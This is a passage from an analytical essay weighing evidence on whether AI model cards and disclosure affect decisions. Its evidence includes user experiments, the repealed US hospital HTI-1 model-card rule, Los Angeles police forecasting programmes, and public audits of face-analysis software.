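In 2022, less than half of the models on Hugging Face had cards, but those models received 90.5% of all downloads. This does not prove that cards attract users, because the developers of popular models have more reason to write one. *What's documented in AI?* therefore also reports an experiment. In November 2022 one of its co-authors, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards averaging about 600 words for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. The researchers compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

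The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the control models, so the cards made no visible difference. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of their control models did not change significantly.

The paper's suggestion that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch is not very convincing, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and should have reduced downloads of the control models too. With groups this small, a burst of interest in a few models could explain much of the difference between the batches. Across all 42 models the average increase was about 12%, nearly all of it from the second batch. The paper calls for larger randomised studies.

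Even a reliable increase in downloads would be hard to interpret. A download shows that someone adopted a model, or at least tried it, but not that they used it properly. A good card should put some people off, because they learn from it that nobody has tested the model for their task. If the new cards worked mainly as advertisements, downloads and misuse could both have risen. The result is also weak evidence about police procurement, since a Hugging Face user can switch models in minutes, while a police force commits to a contract.

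### What readers understand

For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 30 people about the card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The ten who were experts in machine learning, language technology or AI ethics all doubted that an analyst without such expertise would understand a standard card or know how to act on it. Three said terms such as "precision" and "recall" (another name for the true positive rate) could be difficult even for students of the subject.

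The other 20 were analysts who used machine learning at work but had not studied it at university, and their answers supported the experts' doubts. After looking at the standard card, almost half could not correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it was a general text classifier, and one mistook a dataset for the model. Three of those who answered correctly were unsure. The task was hard partly because they had to piece the answer together from two cards, one for the original model and one for the adapted version. One analyst expected to lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds.

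The analysts then tried an interactive card with plainer language, definitions and warnings. They could type in their own sentences, disagree with the model's answers and see how well it performed on groups they chose. Eighteen of the 20 found this card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. But they always saw the standard card first, so some of the improvement may have come from spending more time on the same model. Many of the changes they liked, such as the layout and the warnings, would also work in a non-interactive card.

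Neither card helped much with ethics or unintended uses. Only four analysts thought the interactive card's examples on sensitive subjects could stimulate discussion. One asked how they were supposed to know what an unintended use was. Another thought "bias" was a technical term unrelated to discrimination. This is a serious problem for police forecasts, because the most important limits concern what officers do with them. A crime analyst can apply a rule that a forecast must not form any part of the reason for a stop, but not an instruction to "consider ethical implications".

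Some patients had similar trouble with a simpler document. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* (2025), Yoo, Stroud and colleagues showed 18 patients a phone-sized label for each of two hypothetical heart-care tools. Most patients liked the labels, but two preferred to have a clinician explain the tool, and one of them expected to misinterpret the text. Four wanted to know what would happen if the tool made a mistake.

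One label listed an "accuracy" of 84% for a watch app that detects irregular heartbeats. The figure was actually the app's precision, and readers had to click "read more" to see its true positive rate. Whoever writes the summary of a police model's card would also have to choose which figure to put first, and many readers may never reach the second.

### What readers believe

Some of the patients seemed to stop assessing a tool once they saw whether the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared it. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) measured how much such information matters by showing 340 US patients 16 pairs of labels for a hypothetical watch app and asking which device they would trust more and which they would rather use. The labels differed in eight ways, and the table gives the effect of each in percentage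 points.

| Change to the label | Chance of being the more trusted device | Chance of being the one patients would use |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions regulatory approval | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| High performance instead of low | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Mentions oversight by a clinician | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Mentions the benefit over usual care | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Patients opt in to data sharing instead of opting out | +9.0 | +10.9 |
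| Mentions endorsement by experts | +7.3 | +9.0 |
| External validation instead of internal | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Proactive safety audits instead of reactive ones | +0.1 | +0.7 |

The effects in the last row are too small to distinguish from chance. Patients preferred the device that performed better, but mentioning approval raised trust at least as much as better performance did, although it gave them no information about how often the device was right. They cared little about external validation (testing on data from outside the developer's own sample), which is strong evidence that the results will hold elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such details were too abstract for lay readers. Performance figures also had less influence on people who found health information harder to read.

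If police buyers reacted in the same way, an official seal of approval would influence them more than a test in their own city. That possibility is concerning, but procurement officers may react differently because they compare bids for a living and can ask a specialist. The experiment also measured stated trust in a hypothetical device. Greater trust is an improvement only if the device deserves it, which the study could not test.

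### When a single accuracy figure is not enough

Other experiments gave people information about a model and then measured their decisions. Information about quality helped most when people could use it to tell good predictions or models from bad ones. A single accuracy figure for the whole model helped much less.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 participants 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely the person in each photograph was to be over 21. After each answer, an AI gave its verdict and the participant could revise the estimate. About half the participants were told that the AI was right 76% of the time, and were reminded with every verdict that it correctly classified 83% of people over 21 and 70% of those under 21. The rest were not given these accuracy figures.

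Participants who received the disclosure revised their estimates in much the same way as those who did not, and the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. Across both groups, accuracy rose from 61.8% before the AI's verdict to 66.2% afterwards, although always following the AI would have given 76.3%. In a survey at the end, the informed group had a somewhat better idea of how reliable an "over 21" verdict was, but this had not changed how they used it.

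The figures they received were also difficult to apply. Someone who sees the verdict "over 21" needs to know how often that verdict is right (its precision), which depends on what share of the people are over 21. Here the share was half. Out of 100 people over 21 and 100 under, the AI would label 83 of the first group and 30 of the second as over 21, so the verdict would be right 83 times out of 113, or 73%. Participants could not calculate this because they did not know that the split was even. Readers of a police card that gives the true and false positive rates but no base rate cannot work out the precision either. This may not explain the whole result, because the overall figure of 76% was reason enough to rely on the AI more.

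In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared a single accuracy figure with information about each case. They asked 272 people to read 40 short profiles each and judge whether the person described earned more than $80,000 a year. Four of the five groups had help from an AI that was right about 32 of the 40 profiles. The table gives each group's score and the odds that its members followed the AI, relative to the group that saw only the AI's answer. Odds are the chance of following the AI divided by the chance of not following it.

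| What participants saw | Correct answers | Odds of following, AI right | Odds of following, AI wrong and display cautious | Odds of following, AI wrong and display overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| The AI's answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The answer, and that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| The answer, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
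| The answer, and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The 80% figure made people more likely to follow the AI overall, but not noticeably better at recognising its mistakes, and their scores did not improve significantly. More trust alone could not have raised scores much, because following the AI every time would have given a score of 80%, only two points higher than people achieved without it.

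Information about each case did improve decisions. Both groups that received it did significantly better than the group without an AI. They followed good advice more often, and rejected bad advice more often when the display gave a warning. But when the AI was wrong and the display was overconfident, they were more likely to follow its advice than people who didn't see the information. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the display was misleading for half of the AI's mistakes. They also recruited the group without an AI separately, so the comparison with that group's scores is less reliable.

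The AI's accuracy for similar people is a disaggregated result, like the separate figures for north and south on the example city's card. It helped because people saw it while they were making the decision. A crime analyst is unlikely to open a model card before every shift, so the developer could print the chance of a recorded crime beside each flag. The developer would have to correct that figure for any downsampling, or commanders would be overconfident in almost every flag.

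### Choosing between models

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that customers would use cards to compare models. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 330 people, who each made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw an accuracy label for each. The labels were only partly reliable, because a third of the bad systems also had a high accuracy score.

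The labels helped people avoid the bad AI systems but did not change how often people used an AI. When three of the ten systems were bad, participants with labels got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten decisions than those without. The gain was 0.8 when six were bad and was not significant when nine were bad.

Partial disclosure stops working in a poor market because most of the systems with a high accuracy score are bad. With three bad systems, eight have a high score and seven of those are good, so picking one of the eight at random gives the right answer about 81% of the time. With nine bad systems, four have a high score and only one of those is good, so picking one of the four at random gives the right answer about 34% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Participants in that market would have done better to decide for themselves, but many still used the AI.

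Another 30 people were offered nine bad systems and one good one, with full information that always let them identify the good one. They got about three more answers right in every ten decisions than people without information. They used an AI for only 57.7% of decisions, although a system that was right 90% of the time was always available. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this.

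People may care more about controlling a model than understanding it. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals. All of them learned that a model's average error was 80 bicycles, and some also saw charts of how it used the weather and time of day. Of those who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who saw the charts chose it, compared with 60.2% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. When participants could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose it, compared with 51.1% when they could not.

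The charts explained the model's logic rather than its quality. The result therefore suggests that releasing code or a list of inputs, as CivicScape did, may have little effect on whether customers adopt a model, but it is not evidence against publishing error rates. The charts may also have had an effect too small for the study to detect. Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect reliably.

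### How far the results apply to police

Procurement officers most resemble the participants who chose between AI systems. The result supports publishing comparable figures, especially those on which a poor model cannot score well. For crime forecasts, precision at a fixed number of flags, shown next to the result for a simple map, would distinguish good bids from poor ones much better than accuracy would. But the participants made a new choice every round and learned immediately whether they had been right. A police force may choose once in several years, from vendors that publish different figures or none, and never find out how the rejected model would have performed.

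Crime analysts resemble the 20 analysts who misread the standard card, because they work with data but may not have studied machine learning. They will probably make similar mistakes with a police card, and plain language and worked examples should help. It is less certain that information about each case would help them too. The AI in the income experiment was right four times out of five, whereas the example model's flags are right one time in 81. An analyst who sees "1.2%" beside every flag might use the forecasts carefully or ignore them.

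**Commanders** differ the most from the participants in these experiments, who earned a bonus for correct answers. A commander may face criticism for ignoring a flag before a robbery but not for sending 80 patrols to quiet streets. That gives commanders a reason to follow forecasts even if they have read and believed the error rates. Letting them override the model might make them more willing to use it, as in the bicycle experiment, but they would not necessarily use it better.

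None of these experiments properly tested the last step, because all the participants were free to act on what they learned. Camden's officers lacked that freedom because they did not know which of their orders came from the software.

### A trial with police forces

A direct test could begin with a mock tender. Researchers would ask procurement officers from different forces to choose between two forecasting models and a simple map. One model would forecast better than the map, while the other would forecast worse but have a higher advertised accuracy. Every officer would receive the vendors' brochures, and a random half would also receive a model card for each product. The main outcome would be the share of officers who chose the better model. If 40% did so without the cards and 60% with them, about 100 officers in each group would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

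With this design, researchers could count a card as successful when it deterred buyers from a bad model, which they could not do in the download experiment. The design would still leave out the politics and personal contacts involved in a real purchase, and would not show what happened once police used the model.

To test whether model cards change decisions, researchers would need police forces that already use a forecast. They would randomly assign whole police districts to three groups. Commanders in the first group would receive only the daily map. Those in the second would receive the same map, the model card and a short briefing. Those in the third would receive all of this, and their maps would also show the chance of a recorded crime beside each flag and a list of permitted actions. Assigning districts for the whole trial is better than alternating by week, because commanders would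 still remember the card in the weeks without it.

The researchers would log who opened the card and how much of it each person read. They would ask commanders how many flags out of 100 they expected to be correct, whether they believed the published figure, and whether they could change the patrol plan. The answers would show which of the five steps had failed. The main outcome would be stops per patrol hour in flagged cells, along with the length of visits and recorded crime.

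Such a trial would have to be large. If officers make 3 stops per 100 patrol hours, detecting a one-fifth drop in that rate would take about 12,000 patrol hours in each group. In practice it would take more, because officers in the same district tend to behave alike. One city has too few districts for this, so several forces would have to take part.

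## What changed where disclosure was required or forced

Nobody has run such a trial, so the best evidence on real decisions comes from places where a law required disclosure or campaigners forced it. For nearly two years, American hospitals had a legal right to something very like a model card for many of their predictive tools. In Los Angeles, campaigners and an inspector general revealed how the police used PredPol and a second programme, LASER.

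### Model cards for hospital software

Many of the predictive tools hospitals use are built into their patient record software. A sepsis alert, for example, scores each patient's risk of a life-threatening reaction to infection and warns staff when the score passes a threshold. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use it.

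A rule known as HTI-1 added a disclosure duty. From January 2025, certified software that supplied a predictive tool had to give its users 31 "source attributes", which ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* itself calls "model card" requirements. The entries had to be in plain language and available on screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). They match the 2019 template fairly closely:

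| Part of the 2019 template | Closest source attributes | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, funder, and what the tool's output is | HTI-1 adds the funder |
| Intended use | Purpose, patients, users, role in the decision, out-of-scope uses and known risks | HTI-1 asks whether the tool informs or replaces a clinician's judgement |
| Factors | Use of demographic and social data as inputs | HTI-1 has no general list of conditions that affect performance |
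| Metrics | None of its own | HTI-1 does not ask for the threshold or the reason for choosing a measure |
| Evaluation data | Who tested the tool on outside data, where, and on which patients | HTI-1 asks specifically for outside tests |
| Training data | Which patients the developer included, and how well they represent those the tool will score | HTI-1 asks whether the data suit the place of use |
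| Quantitative analyses | Validity and fairness in the developer's data and in outside data, and any studies of patient outcomes | HTI-1 does not ask for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Steps taken to make the output fair and reduce bias | HTI-1 does not ask who might be harmed and how |
| Caveats and recommendations | How often the developer monitors, corrects and updates the tool | The template has no entry for upkeep |

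HTI-1 was stricter on upkeep, which all ten cards in Puhlfürß and colleagues' sample left out. It also covered effects on patients. The equivalent for a police forecast would be disclosing whether anyone had tested if patrols reduce crime.

But the rule had gaps. A developer with no outside test could mark that entry as unavailable. Certification bodies checked that the software could display the attributes but did not repeat the developer's tests. Software companies had to fill in the attributes only for tools they supplied as part of their products. Only users of the software could look up the attributes, which excluded patients.

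### Why the government removed them

ONC proposed repealing the requirement in December 2025. It made the repeal final on October 26, 2026, in a rule known as HTI-5, and the requirement ends on December 28. The proposal, ASTP/ONC (2025), gives four reasons besides the Trump administration's orders to remove barriers to AI:

- Software developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or the technical background to use the attributes while treating patients.
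- ONC had found no evidence of the benefits it had predicted. Its forecast for sepsis alone was savings of up to $3 billion over ten years, because hospitals would choose models that caught more cases.
- Technology companies outside the certification programme sold similar tools without any such duty.
- Developers found the requirements burdensome and thought they held back innovation.

To support the first reason, ONC cited a letter from the EHR Association, which represents record software companies. The letter is dated April 2025, less than four months after the requirement began. ONC added that it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute, or that the cards had led a hospital to drop a bad algorithm or test one on its own patients.

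The lack of evidence counts for less because no one had looked for it. Software can easily log who opens a page, and the same proposal reports that customers of Epic, a large record software company, had used a different feature to reconcile 66 million medications. ONC cites no such count for the attributes. The companies best placed to produce one belonged to an industry whose association wanted the requirement removed. When the final rule came out, the EHR Association (2026) was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

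The argument about uneven rules is stronger. If a hospital can buy a sepsis alert with a model card from a certified company or without one from an uncertified company, only the certified company bears the burden of disclosure, and the hospital cannot compare the two products. But that is equally a reason to extend the duty to uncertified companies, which ONC said it lacked the authority to do.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC justified the final rule on similar grounds. It said that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic objects that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves only the discrimination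 rule.

The $1.55 billion saving reported for the HTI-5 rule is a poor guide to what the cards cost, because it covers the whole rule. The rule removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven, and the cards account for only part of one of the revised criteria. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports savings of $108.1 million a year, continuing indefinitely, which are worth about $1.55 billion today when future savings are discounted at 7% a year.

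### Who the readers were

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them. Some argued that ONC was wrong to judge the cards by their usefulness to clinicians, who have no reason to study how a developer validated an alert and could not switch it off for the whole hospital anyway. The committees that buy software, approve new tools and investigate accidents do have that power. They can check the card before a tool goes live and use it later as a record of what the developer promised.

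That is a good reply to the complaint about busy clinicians. It does not fully answer ONC, which had found no evidence of use by administrators either. Several commenters did offer evidence of demand:

- The California Department of Justice (2026) had been asking hospitals about their algorithms since August 2022. Many relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally could not see how it worked, and reported that vendors treated important information as proprietary.
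- The same letter cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The coalition had also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems.
- WEDI, a health technology association, had heard from physicians that the decision-support requirement was valuable.
- The head of the American Medical Association warned that removing the cards "would weaken trust in clinical AI", Healthcare Dive reported.

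This evidence suggests that hospitals want the information, but it doesn't show that they use the cards. The California inquiry began more than two years before the attributes were available, so its early findings describe the problem the cards were supposed to solve. Members of a coalition for trustworthy AI are also unlikely to call transparency unimportant. The 36 health systems could even support ONC's position, since they got model cards without this rule.

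The online guide *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* comes closest to reporting actual use. It claims that the requirement led several major academic medical centres to adopt the model card as a standard format for AI tools, but gives no figures. Its checklist for new clinical tools requires the source attributes. Nobody seems to have published a count of hospitals that rejected, retested or switched off a tool because of a source attribute.

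Neither ONC nor those who opposed the removal therefore knew whether the requirement had worked when ONC ended it. California suggested revising the cards if providers found them difficult to use. ONC scaled back other parts of its proposal, removing 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34, but it still ended the model card requirement.

Hospitals can still demand the same 31 entries in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group may well get them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may not have anyone who knows what to ask for.

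The discrimination rule gives hospitals a reason to try, because it requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and the attributes listed such inputs. But leaving out race is not enough to prevent bias. The California letter describes a widely used algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. A card would have helped only if it stated plainly that the algorithm predicted cost and the reader understood why cost differs from need. In police forecasting, recorded crime differs from actual crime in the same way.

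### What came out in Los Angeles

No law required the Los Angeles police to publish a model card. The force began two forecasting programmes in 2011, PredPol and LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration). PredPol's aftershock model flagged squares on a map. LASER, which used software from Palantir, marked out zones for extra patrols and listed "chronic offenders" for officers to track and interview.

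LASER ranked people with a points system. Someone got five points for being in a gang, for example, and one for each recorded contact with the police. An officer who stopped a listed person therefore raised that person's score, which gave other officers a reason to stop them again. A model card that listed police contacts as an input would have exposed this feedback loop. Instead, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, requested records about LASER and sued the city for them in February 2018.

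| Date | What the public learned, or what else happened | What the police did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | The coalition published a critical report and asked the police inspector general for a review | |
| Summer 2018 | Campaigners filled a hearing of the civilian Police Commission, which ordered the review | Suspended the chronic offender list in August |
| March 2019 | The inspector general published the review | Ended the rest of LASER in April |
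| October 2019 | | Announced changes to PredPol |
| April 2020 | The pandemic squeezed the city's budget | Ended PredPol |

Rights groups had told the commission that the programmes relied on data from racial profiling. The American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California spoke at the hearing, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. The commission sets policy for the police, and its inspector general can see internal records that a campaign group would have to sue for.

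The result was *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General. The 48-page review described training in the programmes as "informal", Courthouse News reported. Police had applied the programmes inconsistently and sometimes kept poor records, according to MyNewsLA. The inspector general could not determine whether PredPol had helped reduce crime, the Los Angeles Times later reported in *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data to predict where crimes will* (2019).

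The inspector general found that after eight years the department could not tell whether the forecasts did any good, which is different from finding that they were bad. Model cards do not normally contain this kind of finding. The published trial had estimated a 7.4% reduction in crime, so a buyer who had seen only the trial would have had a much more favourable impression.

### Disclosure, money and protest

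Disclosure was probably the main reason LASER ended. The police suspended the list within weeks of the hearing and dropped the rest of the programme a month after the inspector general's review, when the city faced no pandemic or sudden budget crisis. The review's published findings cannot have caused the suspension, which came seven months earlier. The coalition's report, the crowded hearing and the prospect of a review all preceded the suspension, and the timing does not show which of them mattered. Doubts inside the department may also have contributed.

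The case that the review led police to drop PredPol is weaker. They kept it for 13 months after the review, with some changes, and cited the budget when they ended it. That explanation is believable because the pandemic had cut the city's income. The decision came a month before the killing of George Floyd, so the nationwide protests that followed his death cannot explain it. The local campaign had already been running for years.

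These causes may also have worked together. A police chief who has to cut spending can easily drop a programme with no demonstrated benefit and a record of bad publicity, so the review may have made PredPol more vulnerable to budget cuts. One could test this by checking whether the department also cut tools of similar cost that had good evaluations, but no such comparison seems to exist.

Other police forces stopped using place-based forecasts around this time, some without a review like the one in Los Angeles, and Chicago ended its person-based list in November 2019. Los Angeles might therefore have dropped PredPol anyway. Its police department also kept data-driven policing as a priority, so dropping PredPol may not have changed where officers went. The best evidence of an effect on residents would come from comparing stops in the formerly flagged squares before and after April 2020.

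### Public audits of face analysis

Better measurements exist for a different kind of forced disclosure, in which outsiders test products and publish results that name the companies. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, classified 1,270 photographs of members of parliament as male or female. The software made few mistakes on lighter-skinned men but many on darker-skinned women. They informed the companies and published the figures in early 2018.

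Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 | Error overall, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
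| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months of it. By August 2018, each of them performed better than both of the companies the audit had not named, and the gap was widest for the group the audit had highlighted.

Because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, the comparison can't rule out that they improved just as much from a worse start. The study shows that the named companies improved and that the unnamed ones were behind in 2018, but not that naming a company caused a bigger improvement. Face analysis was also getting better generally. The companies knew what kind of photographs the researchers had used, so they could have concentrated on similar ones. Even so, the speed of the new releases and the large gains for one neglected group make it likely that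 the audit had some effect.

After the first audit, IBM announced that its new version made errors on about 3.5% of darker-skinned women in the company's own test on similar photographs. In an outside test, Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. Differences in method can produce such a gap without any dishonesty, but a customer would not have known about it from IBM's figure alone.

Epic's sepsis alert had a similar history. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The alert missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis and was raised for 18% of all hospital stays. Its AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, was 63%, compared with 76% to 83% in the company's documentation. Epic overhauled the model in 2022, more than two years before HTI-1 required source attributes,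 so an outside test and bad publicity led to the improvement without a mandatory card.

### Power, checking and timing

Disclosure seems to have had an effect when it reached someone who could act on it. The Police Commission could order a review and change policy, and the face analysis companies could retrain their own models. HTI-1's information went to clinicians, most of whom could do no more than ignore an alert. Hospital committees could reject a tool, but ONC never required anyone to send them the attributes or record what they decided. For a police force, the test is likewise whether the card affects decisions by the council members who approve the contract and the commanders who set the patrol rules, not whether patrol officers open it.

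Los Angeles and both software audits also had independent checking, which the hospital rule lacked. Such checking can produce facts that no developer could have put in a model card at release. Medicare is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians who reviewed its decisions raised that to 84%, reversing about 58% of the cases the AI had not approved. These reversals became known only because clinicians checked the AI's decisions and Medicare recorded the results. Nonalgorithmic reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit records of the pilot showing that Medicare had sent compliance demands to four of its six vendors. Medicare pays the vendors partly out of what it saves on denied requests, which Nonalgorithmic considers the kind of fact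 the hospital labels were meant to disclose.

Timing also mattered. Los Angeles could stop using its programmes at any point, and a software company can release a new version within months. A hospital that has built its routines around an alert will find the alert harder to give up, and a police force in the second year of a five-year contract may have no practical choice but to continue. Buyers should therefore receive the model card before the purchase and any new figures before the renewal.

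These conditions come from looking back at a handful of cases that have other things in common. Newspapers named the organisations responsible when they covered the Los Angeles programmes, the face analysis results and the sepsis alert, whereas showing a source attribute on a hospital screen did not embarrass anyone. Publicity might therefore explain the results equally well as power or independent checking. There is also a selection problem, because people write about disclosures that had consequences. Committees may have filed and forgotten many reports for each one that ended a programme.

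Neither the hospitals nor Los Angeles had a control group. All certified software came under HTI-1 at the same time, which left no comparable set of products without cards, and Los Angeles was a single case. The end of the hospital requirement allows a better comparison, because from December 28 some hospitals will write the 31 attributes into their contracts and others will not. Researchers could record how many predictive tools each hospital tests on its own patients, rejects or switches off, before and after the change. Hospitals that insist on the attributes are probably more careful to begin with, so the comparison would have to allow for that. Software companies could also supply the logs that were missing from the debate over the repeal, starting with how often anyone opened a card in 2025 and 2026.
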